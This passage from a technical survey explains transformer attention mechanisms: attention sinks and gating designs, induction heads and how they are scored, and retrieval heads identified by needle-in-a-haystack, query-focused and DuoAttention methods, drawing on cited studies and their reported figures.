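Ran-Milo studied mathematically whether sinks are needed, using a task based on heads like the apostrophe head. Each sequence opens with a fixed token that carries no content. Every later token carries several numbers drawn independently from a continuous distribution, and one later token, at a random position, is also marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the opening token. At every other position it has to output zero.

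The main theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer with one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$: every position other than the trigger gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to the opening token. Ran-Milo measures error in the worst case over all sequences and positions. The proof works by contradiction:

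1. Suppose the error is almost zero, but at some non-trigger position a fixed share of the attention often goes to ordinary tokens.
2. The output there must be close to zero, so those tokens must contribute almost nothing. They can't do this by cancelling one another out, because the model also has to output zero on very short sequences, where there is little to cancel, and adding tokens to a softmax never raises the weights of those already there. Their value vectors must therefore be close to zero.
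3. Because the content varies continuously, the tokens with near-zero values include two that differ by a fixed amount in one number and agree in all the others.
4. Put each of these tokens between an opening token and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens.
5. The model can't produce that difference. Both tokens have near-zero values, and so does the opening token, which attends only to itself and also has to output zero. Only the trigger's own value vector is left. The model can lengthen or shorten it, but this moves the output along one fixed direction, and the proof picks a number whose effect doesn't lie along it. The error therefore can't be close to zero.

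The head must output information from certain tokens at the trigger, so their values can't be zero, but it must ignore those same tokens everywhere else. With softmax, it can do both only if some other token absorbs the attention.

ReLU attention doesn't have this problem because it replaces every negative score with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so a head can attend to nothing. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task exactly without attending to the opening token. When small models were trained on sequences of 16 tokens, the softmax models formed strong sinks and the ReLU models formed none, as the theorems predict.

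The proof applies to a much simpler model than a working language model. A second theorem extends it to several layers, but guarantees only that a sink forms in at least one layer, at one non-trigger position. The model in that theorem stacks attention layers without feed-forward networks or residual connections. Both theorems assume one head per layer. With several heads, two nonzero outputs could in principle cancel, though the multi-head models that Ran-Milo trained still formed sinks. In a four-layer model, only some heads had sinks.

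The proof also doesn't show how many heads in a real model perform such a task, or how close to zero their outputs have to be. But it gives a reason to doubt methods that only penalize attention to the first token, since a model that needs to switch heads off may form a sink at another token.

### Giving the head a switch of its own

If sinks exist to switch heads off, a model with another way of doing so should stop forming them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants of such a design. In the best one, the model computes a gate from the vector at the current position and multiplies the head's result by it, just before the output matrix:

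$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

Here, $Y$ is the heads' output before gating, $X$ holds the current vectors, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate value near 0 suppresses an entry, and a value near 1 lets it through. The average gate value was 0.116, so the gates were mostly closed.

The table compares versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Activation figures are the maximum in each layer, averaged over layers.

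| Type of gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for every entry of every head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned gate that ignores the text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
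| Gate restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the model can switch off an individual head at an individual token. It persists in the designs that can't do this. A gate shared across heads can't switch off just one of them. A gate on the value vectors depends on the earlier token being read, so it can't close for one query and open for the next. A gate that ignores the text has the same value at every token, and a gate that never falls below 0.5 can't switch anything off. This pattern is some of the best evidence for the no-op account in language models.

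Most of the improvement in perplexity doesn't depend on removing the sink. Sharing the gates left 30.1% of attention on the first token but still gave 85% of the best version's improvement, and the gate that couldn't close gave nearly half. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, which is unrelated to sinks. Gates also made training more stable. At double the learning rate, a 48-layer model had a perplexity of 9.195 without gates and 7.325 with them.

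The missing sink may matter most in long contexts. Qiu and colleagues extended two smaller models, one with gates and one without, to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a set of long-context tests, and the ordinary one scored 79.5. When they stretched both models to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the position encoding, with no further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that the sink adapts badly to changed position encodings, but offer no rigorous explanation. The leak described above may also contribute, since an output gate doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

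Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, tested whether the gate shrinks everything equally. In a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared the attention output just before and after the gate. The gate cut the raw strength of all the patterns they measured by about 95%. After they corrected for overall scale, patterns that followed the most-attended tokens kept 74.0% of their strength, and patterns unrelated to those tokens kept 94.5%. When they replaced each gate with its average over all entries, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%. The gate therefore selectively weakens the structure that concentrated attention creates, mainly by scaling the entries of a vector differently.

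### A sink without a token

A simpler design adds one learned number $b$ to each head, which competes for attention but brings in no value. The weight of token $t$ becomes

$$\tilde\alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\alpha_t\,\sigma\Big(\log\sum_j e^{s_j}-b\Big)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the ordinary softmax weight. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the two forms are equal, so a learned sink logit, as researchers call $b$, is also a gate. The formula matches the one for an ordinary sink, with $b$ in place of the first token's score. The weights on real tokens no longer have to sum to one, and Ran-Milo's theorem no longer applies.

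OpenAI used this design in its open reasoning models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets the head give no attention to any token. Half of the models' attention layers have a window of only 128 tokens. In those layers, a token at position 4,000 can't attend to the first token, which is the usual sink, but the learned bias is still available.

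Because $b$ is the same for every token, the head can close this gate only by giving low scores to everything it reads. An output gate is more flexible because it can close even when the head has found a good match.

Several current models have adopted output gates. The Qwen team, which developed the design, used it in Qwen3-Next. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs through late November 2026, lists gated attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4, Qwen3.8-27B, an 816-billion-parameter Meta model, and Marin's 535-billion-parameter base model. It also lists learned attention sinks in a coding model from Recursive. The entries for Mistral's trillion-parameter model, MiniMax M3's successor, and Aleph Alpha's German-English reasoning model mention neither, but these entries are short fact sheets and may omit details.

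Some of these models have few layers where the usual kind of sink could form. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 24 of 93 layers use gated softmax attention. The other 69 keep a running summary of the text and have no softmax over earlier tokens. Most of the sink studies described so far used models without gates, so their sink counts may not apply to models with gates.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models offer another test of whether sinks are necessary. They start with a text of only blanks and fill it in over many steps, and every token can attend to tokens on both sides. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, found sinks in three of these models, though their positions often changed. In LLaDA-8B, sinks form on punctuation, spaces and end-of-text markers, stay for a few steps and then move or vanish. In Dream-7B, they tend to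 drift from right to left as the text fills in.

The researchers then blocked attention to the strongest sinks during generation. The table shows the share of school mathematics problems each model solved. It includes Llama-3.1-8B, which generates text from left to right, for comparison.

| Sinks blocked | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 54% | 85% |
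| 1 | 79% | 75% | 53% | 2% |
| 5 | 78% | 73% | 54% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 37% | 1% |

Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models tolerate blocked sinks because they fill in only the tokens they are most confident about at each step. If blocking a sink makes some predictions uncertain, the model can fill in those tokens later, while a left-to-right model has to choose its next token immediately.

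The comparison isn't quite fair to Llama. For the diffusion models, the researchers chose which tokens to block using the attention map from the previous step, so they would have missed any sink that had since moved. Another token could also have replaced a blocked sink. For Llama, they used the attention of the latest token, and the sink stays in the same position. The results show that diffusion models don't rely on any one position, but not that they can do without sinks.

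Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* that sinks move far more in diffusion models than in left-to-right ones. They tried to exploit this by giving sink tokens less influence over which of a model's weights to delete. When half of LLaDA's weights were deleted, this change raised average accuracy from 52.70% to 53.18% with one deletion method and from 52.34% to 52.36% with another. These small gains add little to the case that sinks are dispensable, especially since the method deletes weights and leaves the sinks in place.

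*One Token Is Enough* (2026) suggests the opposite. It found that the moving sinks in diffusion models also have unusually small vectors, as a no-op would require, and that adding a dedicated sink token improved the model. Diffusion models may therefore need to switch heads off as other models do, but have more positions that can serve as sinks.

### Telling two kinds of sink apart

All of this assumes that a head does nothing when it attends to a sink. Su and colleagues build that into their definition, under which a sink must receive much more attention than its contribution would suggest. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines sinks by attention alone and argues that two different computations can produce the same pattern. In a no-op sink, the value vector is close to zero and the head writes almost nothing. In a broadcast sink, the value vector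 is of normal size, and the head adds much the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. Both kinds appear as a bright vertical stripe in the attention map.

Their test uses two measurements. The first is the length of the sink's value vector relative to other tokens' values. If a head gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to the sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, then

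$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value and $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 95% of the attention on the sink, an output of at most 0.05 and a longest value of 1, the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.11. A strongly attended sink can't have a large value and still leave the head silent.

The second measurement is the stable rank of the head's output across all tokens, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the output matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. It is roughly the number of independent directions in the output. If every token receives a multiple of one vector, the stable rank is 1. A normal-sized value and a stable rank near 1 indicate a broadcast sink.

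The researchers first checked these signatures on small models trained for one job or the other. A head trained to output zero for some inputs and copy the rest learned a sink with a value vector close to zero. A two-layer model trained to add a rotated copy of one token to all the others learned a sink with a value vector as long as any other token's, and an output with a stable rank of about 1.

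By this test, DINOv2-G, a large image model, contained both kinds of sink. No-op sinks, with values less than a fifth of the usual length, appeared in the early and middle layers, and broadcast-like sinks appeared in the deeper ones. Interventions on pretrained image models supported the distinction. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed the final representations very little, but giving it an ordinary token's value, or blocking attention to it, disrupted them, because those heads needed a token they could attend to that contributed almost nothing. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed the representations substantially.

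Replacing a broadcast sink's value with its value from a different image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary value. Most of what these sinks broadcast therefore seems to be the same for every image, much like a fixed correction. A sink may contribute a lot without carrying information about the input.

In an image model trained from scratch, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The researchers then added a separate channel for sharing information across the whole image and a training penalty that discouraged using attention for this, and broadcast sinks fell to 0.53. Broadcast sinks were rarest when the model had the channel and penalty without gates, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

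Gated language models may contain a similar shift. Qiu and colleagues found that gating made the last layer attend more sharply to individual tokens, but they measured attention to the first token, which would miss broadcast sinks elsewhere in the text. Fesser and colleagues studied only image models, which have no causal mask, so it is still unclear how common broadcast sinks are in language models. The same test would apply to the secondary sinks in a reasoning trace. A line break with a near-zero value would be an off switch, while a digit with a normal-sized value and an output of stable rank near 1 would be broadcasting information to later tokens. Replacing the digit's value with one from another trace would show whether that information depends on the calculation.

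## Induction heads

If a token A is followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. The position it attends to therefore depends on which tokens the text repeats, whereas an attention sink draws attention regardless of the text's content.

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021, in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then defined them by their behaviour, which made it possible to look for them in larger models. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's score as the next prediction (copying).

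### How two heads make the match

A single head can't do this, because its attention score for a position depends only on the vectors at that position and the current one, and the vector at B initially contains no information about the token before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

Take the text "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs", and treat each word as one token:

1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, "Mrs". It writes "preceded by Mrs" into the residual stream there, in directions separate from those that represent "Dursley" itself.
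2. In a later layer, the induction head's key matrix reads those directions, so the key at "Dursley" represents "Mrs".
3. At the second "Mrs", the query matrix reads the current token and produces a query that matches this key. "Dursley" receives most of the attention.
4. The value and output matrices copy "Dursley" to the current position, in a form that makes it more likely as the next token.

The identity of the attended word matters only in the last step, so the induction head would have attended just as strongly to any other word after the first "Mrs". The circuit also works well with a KV cache, whose entries never change, because information about the preceding tokens is already available when the model computes a token's key.

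GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing induction. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. This requires position information in the residual stream, which rotary models don't add because they rotate only the queries and keys.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, tested the two-head account in a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In a two-layer model, he replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the damage this avoided compared with ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token avoided about 65%, so this simple rule leaves out part of what the head does.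 Adding matches on two tokens in a row avoided another 10%.

### Scoring heads on random tokens

The usual test is a prefix-matching score, also called an induction score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, generate 50 random tokens $r_1,\dots,r_{50}$, repeat them as $r'_1,\dots,r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that goes to the right place:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{50}a_{r'_i\to r_{i+1}}$$

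Here $a_{r'_i\to r_{i+1}}$ is the attention weight that the repeated token $r'_i$ gives to $r_{i+1}$, the token right after its earlier occurrence. The score is divided by the total attention, so it lies between 0 and 1, and is averaged over 1,000 random sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times, and three induction heads they examined in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94.

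Repeated sequences of random tokens rule out the possibility that a head is relying on common word patterns, because only the earlier occurrence of a token can indicate what comes next. In ordinary English, a head might attend to "Dursley" because names often follow "Mrs".

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not what it writes, so it covers only half of the definition of an induction head. In models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, meaning that the heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to. A search based on attention alone would include these heads, although they are not induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) relies on the prefix-matching score but notes that it is a proxy and that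 confirming an induction head requires checking the mechanism.

### An abrupt change during training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, many of them at dozens of points during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and called this improvement in-context learning. In models with at least two layers, it rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, then stayed nearly constant. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change produced a visible bump in the training curve. One-layer models, which can't form the two-head circuit, didn't show this rise in in-context learning.

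Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tests a modified architecture in which each key can mix in the previous token's key. This removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier in training than they otherwise did.

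Ablations provided the most direct evidence, showing that nearly all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward networks came from induction heads. The researchers froze the attention weights from a normal run, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, and set one head's output to zero. This isolates what a head adds to later values, but not how it affects where later heads attend, so it would largely miss the contribution of the previous-token head, even though the circuit depends on it.

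The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and had only 14 or 15 training snapshots of each. They describe their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models as correlational. Other circuits that combine heads from different layers might form at the same time and account for much of that learning.

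Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than literal copying. One attended to the corresponding word in another language. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention from the colons went to earlier examples of the right category. Both heads also passed the random-token test, so a head that passes by copying exact tokens may do something more abstract in ordinary text.

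### Which heads learn from examples

Yin and Steinhardt tested the broader claim on 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They used few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model must apply the same rule to a new case. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself. They identified function vector heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples, inserting a head's average output from correct prompts, and measuring how much more likely the right answer became.

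Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap. But function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so ablating the strongest induction heads could also remove some heads that represent tasks. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, leaving the top heads of the other kind in place.

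In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally.

This is compatible with the earlier result, because Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Neither measure tests reasoning. A model writing a reasoning trace has to reuse the trace's own variables and intermediate results, which is arguably closer to predicting later text from earlier text than to learning a task from examples.

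The two kinds of head also seem related during training. In the Pythia models, a family with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later fell, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

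### Copying tokens and copying words

Many words consist of several tokens, and a head that copies one token at a time can't easily translate or paraphrase them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind of induction head, the concept induction head, which copies a whole word or name.

One experiment placed a multi-token word such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing") after a random sequence, then repeated the sequence. At the point where the word was due to start again, the experiment patched each head's output into a run whose first half had been replaced with other tokens. If this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token, the head was probably carrying more than the next token. For ordinary token induction heads, the experiment used random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

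When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", token induction heads attend to its first token, "window", and concept induction heads attend to its last, "ane", where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. An induction score based only on the next token would therefore miss many concept heads.

Ablations in Llama-2-7B showed that token and concept induction heads have different functions. Without its strongest token induction heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing its strongest concept induction heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. The model could still copy English words after either group was removed, since the other group could do it. Results were similar in two other models but less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

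After its 32 strongest token induction heads were removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy. Llama-3-8B, with the same number removed, rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. A reasoning model could similarly restate an earlier plan in new words without these heads, but it probably relies more on token induction to reproduce an exact number or variable name.

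Feucht and colleagues also patched the outputs of concept heads from one translation prompt into another. When the first prompt translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and the second translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word's meaning.

### Attention that follows content

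Induction heads are the clearest case of concentrated attention that follows content, because we can predict from the content exactly where the attention should go. When "Mrs" appears again after "Mrs Dursley", the head attends to the earlier "Dursley". If the first "Mrs" becomes "Miss", the match disappears, and if the first "Mrs Dursley" moves to another line, the attention moves with it. Attention sinks, by contrast, stay at the first position even when the tokens are random.

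The same head can attend both to matching tokens and to the first token. Scherlis's approximation had to include both, which fits the idea that a head uses the first token as a sink when it has nothing to copy. To reduce the effect of sinks on head scores, Feucht and colleagues weighted attention by the length of the value vectors.

Where a head attends doesn't prove what it carries. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tests this directly by changing the value vector at the source position, which holds the content a head reads. One test sentence was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models tend to favour "John", the repeated name. A group of heads, selected using separate prompts, contributed to this error.

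They then replaced those heads' value vectors at the first "John" with the ones from a sentence that had "Mary" in that position. They left the text, the second "John" and the keys at the first "John" unchanged. The heads should have kept supporting "John" if they only signalled that some name had appeared twice, but switched to supporting "Mary" if they carried the name itself.

The table shows the change in each name's score (its logit, before the final softmax) at the checkpoint where the model did worst.

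| Model | Original name | Substituted name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, retrained | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| Pythia 160M | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.364 | +0.417 |

The support shifted to the substituted name in every model. The odds of that name over the original rose about 72-fold in the official 160M model and about 2.2-fold in the 1B model. The broadcast sinks in image models, by contrast, carried mostly the same content for every image.

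Dahiya and Blondin call these heads "copying heads" and don't identify them as induction heads. In the example sentence, the earlier "to" is followed by "the", so literal induction from the final "to" would predict "the" rather than either name. But the same test would work on an induction head. In a trace containing "radius = 7", a researcher could replace the head's value vector at "7" with one from a trace containing "radius = 9", then check whether 9 became more likely after the next "radius =". A positive result would show that the head carries the number, but not that the final answer depends on it.

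### When an accurate match doesn't help

Copying heads can pass on information accurately and still push a model toward the wrong token. At the checkpoint where each model did worst, Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, and the model's preference for the correct name increased. Later in training, the same replacement helped much less, and not consistently.

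Olsson and colleagues found a simpler example in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". After induction heads formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter", because the exact match on "Mrs" led it to predict "Dursley" again.

Reasoning traces offer many chances for this kind of error. If a model writes "x = 3" and then corrects it to "x = 5", a later "x =" matches both statements equally well. The basic induction rule does not favor the correction, so the model needs other information to choose between the two values.

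Other heads can supply some of the information that induction heads use to find the right tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used sequences in which a hidden context determined which tokens tended to follow which. Ablating heads whose outputs revealed that context made induction heads attend to the right tokens less often. It also reduced the model's accuracy much more than ablating the same number of random heads did.

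Context can also affect whether induction heads attend to a repeated word. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) gave models sentences such as one in which Mary will study philosophy in "France or Spain" or mathematics in "Germany or France". The text continued with "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or", where repeating "France" makes sense because the two mentions go with different subjects. In Llama-2-7B, nine heads that Feucht and colleagues had linked to induction attended strongly to the second "France". They didn't after a plain list that also mentioned one country twice.

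The heads' attention was much weaker when the first sentence had "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France", even though the meaning was the same, so it still depended partly on word order. Boguraev and colleagues recorded this attention but did not ablate the heads, so the experiment doesn't establish that the heads caused the repetition.

In principle, induction could also keep a model in a loop. Suppose each repetition of a phrase adds a matching position that scores 6.9 higher than each of 4,000 other tokens. One match receives about 20% of the attention, five together receive about 55%, and ten receive about 71%. Because all the matches point to the same next token, each repetition makes another more likely unless something else in the model counteracts it.

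This calculation shows how a loop could sustain itself, but not how often that happens or what starts it. None of the experiments in this section ablated induction heads while a reasoning model was looping. Loops can have other causes, such as deleting important tokens from the KV cache. A researcher could separate these explanations by ablating induction heads once a loop has begun and checking whether the model leaves it sooner than after ablating matched control heads.

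## Retrieval heads

An induction head can continue a phrase the model has already begun to repeat, but to answer a question about a long text, a model first has to find the right passage, which may be thousands of tokens back. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that do this and named them retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. Other researchers have since used the name for heads found with quite different tests, which often pick out different heads.

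### Scoring heads with a needle in a haystack

Wu and colleagues' test builds on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The experimenter inserts a short statement (the needle) at a random place in a long, unrelated text (the haystack), then asks a question that can be answered only from the needle. In one example, the needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

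As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold. Its highest attention weight must fall on a position inside the needle, and the token at that position must be the one the model writes next. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which the head gets credit:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ gets credit for copying.

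For example, a model might copy the whole needle "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", which is six tokens if each word counts as one. One head might behave as follows.

| Word the model writes | Where the head attends most | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| a | "a" in the needle | Yes |
| sandwich | First token of the whole text | No |
| in | "Dolores" in the needle | No |
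| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | Yes |

The head scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

The score counts only a head's highest attention weight, so it can miss a head that contributes to retrieval. Suppose that when the model generates "sandwich", the head gives 0.45 of its attention to the first token and 0.40 to "sandwich" in the needle. The score doesn't count the head at this step. But if the first token is an attention sink, its value vector is usually short, so most of the head's output would still come from "sandwich".

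The score also can't separate retrieval from induction. When the model has just written "Dolores", an induction head attends to the token after the earlier "Dolores", which is "Park", and this counts toward its retrieval score. A head that only did induction would probably get credit for "a", "in" and "Park", because the words before them are rare in the haystack. It would miss "eat", where it has nothing to match yet, and might miss "sandwich" and "Dolores", since "a" and "in" occur throughout the text. If it missed all three, it would score 0.5.

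Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its retrieval score averages more than 0.1 over about 600 tests. The tests cover three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 positions in each text. In models from four families, between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and about 3% to 6% passed the threshold.

Fine-tuning changes these heads little. The heads' scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in its later versions, including ones trained further on long texts or for chat. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, as expected, because heads with the same number in unrelated models don't correspond to each other.

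### What happens without them

When Wu and colleagues ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50%. Ablating 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

The errors changed as more retrieval heads were ablated. With only the strongest ones ablated, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. With more ablated, the model produced a fluent but made-up answer, such as going to the beach. Models sometimes produced made-up answers without any ablation too, and in those cases the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token. This fits the no-op account of attention sinks, since a head with nothing to copy should write almost nothing.

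Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on school mathematics and other questions. Ablating retrieval heads hurt its answers when it wrote out its reasoning first, but barely affected them when it answered directly. In the failed reasoning, the model often overlooked facts stated in the question. The researchers suggest that the direct answers came mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward networks, which the model can use without retrieving anything from the prompt.

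### Scoring attention from the question

Copying is a narrow kind of retrieval. A model that paraphrases a passage has used it without repeating its tokens, and the original score would miss this. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score heads before the model writes anything. They measure how much attention the question's tokens give to the passages that contain the evidence:

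$$\text{QRscore}_h=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q\in q}\;\sum_{t_d\in D^*}A_h^{t_q\to t_d}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ holds the relevant passages, and $A_h^{t_q\to t_d}$ is the attention weight from a question token to a passage token. If the four tokens of a question give the right passage 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0 of their attention, the head scores 0.15. The researchers average this score over real tasks, such as questions about long chat histories, and call the highest-scoring heads QRHeads.

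In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 QRHeads and the top 32 original retrieval heads had eight in common. Two random sets of that size would share one on average, since the model has 1,024 heads, so the two definitions are related but mostly select different heads. Among the top 64, they shared 32. Chance variation in the examples explains only part of the difference between the two sets, because QRHeads found from three separate samples of questions shared at least 51 of their top 64.

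QRHeads also seem to matter more than the original retrieval heads, even on the needle test that defines those heads. Ablating 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B made the model fail the test almost completely, whereas ablating 32 original heads did far less damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was clear with 16 heads ablated but smaller with 32.

QRHeads differ from the original heads in both formula and data, so Zhang and colleagues also tried the new formula on the old needle data. They then used each set of heads to search chat histories and measured what share of the relevant messages appeared among the top results.

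| How the heads were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Copying score, needle data | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| QRscore, needle data | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| QRscore, chat histories | 85.6% | 83.2% |

Most of the improvement in Qwen came from the formula, and in Llama the formula and the data contributed about equally.

When ranking passages, the researchers subtract the attention each passage gets from an empty question, "N/A". This simple step corrects for architectural artifacts, because attention that a passage gets regardless of the question can't show that it is relevant.

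QRscore still measures only where a head attends. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of a head that puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" in a text when the correct answer is "Yuki". The head writes a vector at right angles to the direction that would make "Yuki" more likely, so it adds nothing to the answer. The paper proposes a score that uses the value-output half of the head. For each position the head reads from, the score measures how far the vector it writes points towards the correct answer.

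### Testing which heads need the middle of the text

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang et al., 2024) classifies a head as a retrieval head if limiting its attention to attention sinks and recent tokens significantly changes the model's output. Heads that don't need the middle of the text are called streaming heads. StreamingLLM, also led by Guangxuan Xiao, applied the same restriction to every head.

To find the retrieval heads, the researchers mix two versions of each head's output:

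$$\text{output}=\alpha\cdot\text{full attention}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{sinks and recent tokens only}$$

Every gate $\alpha$ starts at 1. The model then has to recall ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in a long text. Training adjusts only the gates to minimize the sum of two terms: the squared difference between the model's final vectors and those it would produce with full attention, and 0.05 times the sum of the gates. A gate therefore stays high only if lowering it would harm passkey recall enough to raise the first term by more than it lowers the second.

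This test accounts for the value vectors and what later layers do with them. It is also gentler than ablation, because a restricted head keeps its attention sink and can still do local work such as tracking grammar. Using Mistral-7B and the same passkey data, the researchers found that selecting heads by their gates preserved recall much better than selecting them by attention patterns. But passkeys are another form of literal copying, so the test may miss heads that retrieve by meaning.

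Xiao and colleagues also select many more heads than the 3% to 6% that pass Wu and colleagues' threshold. To match full attention on the needle test, they let 25% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 50% in Llama-3-8B attend to the whole text.

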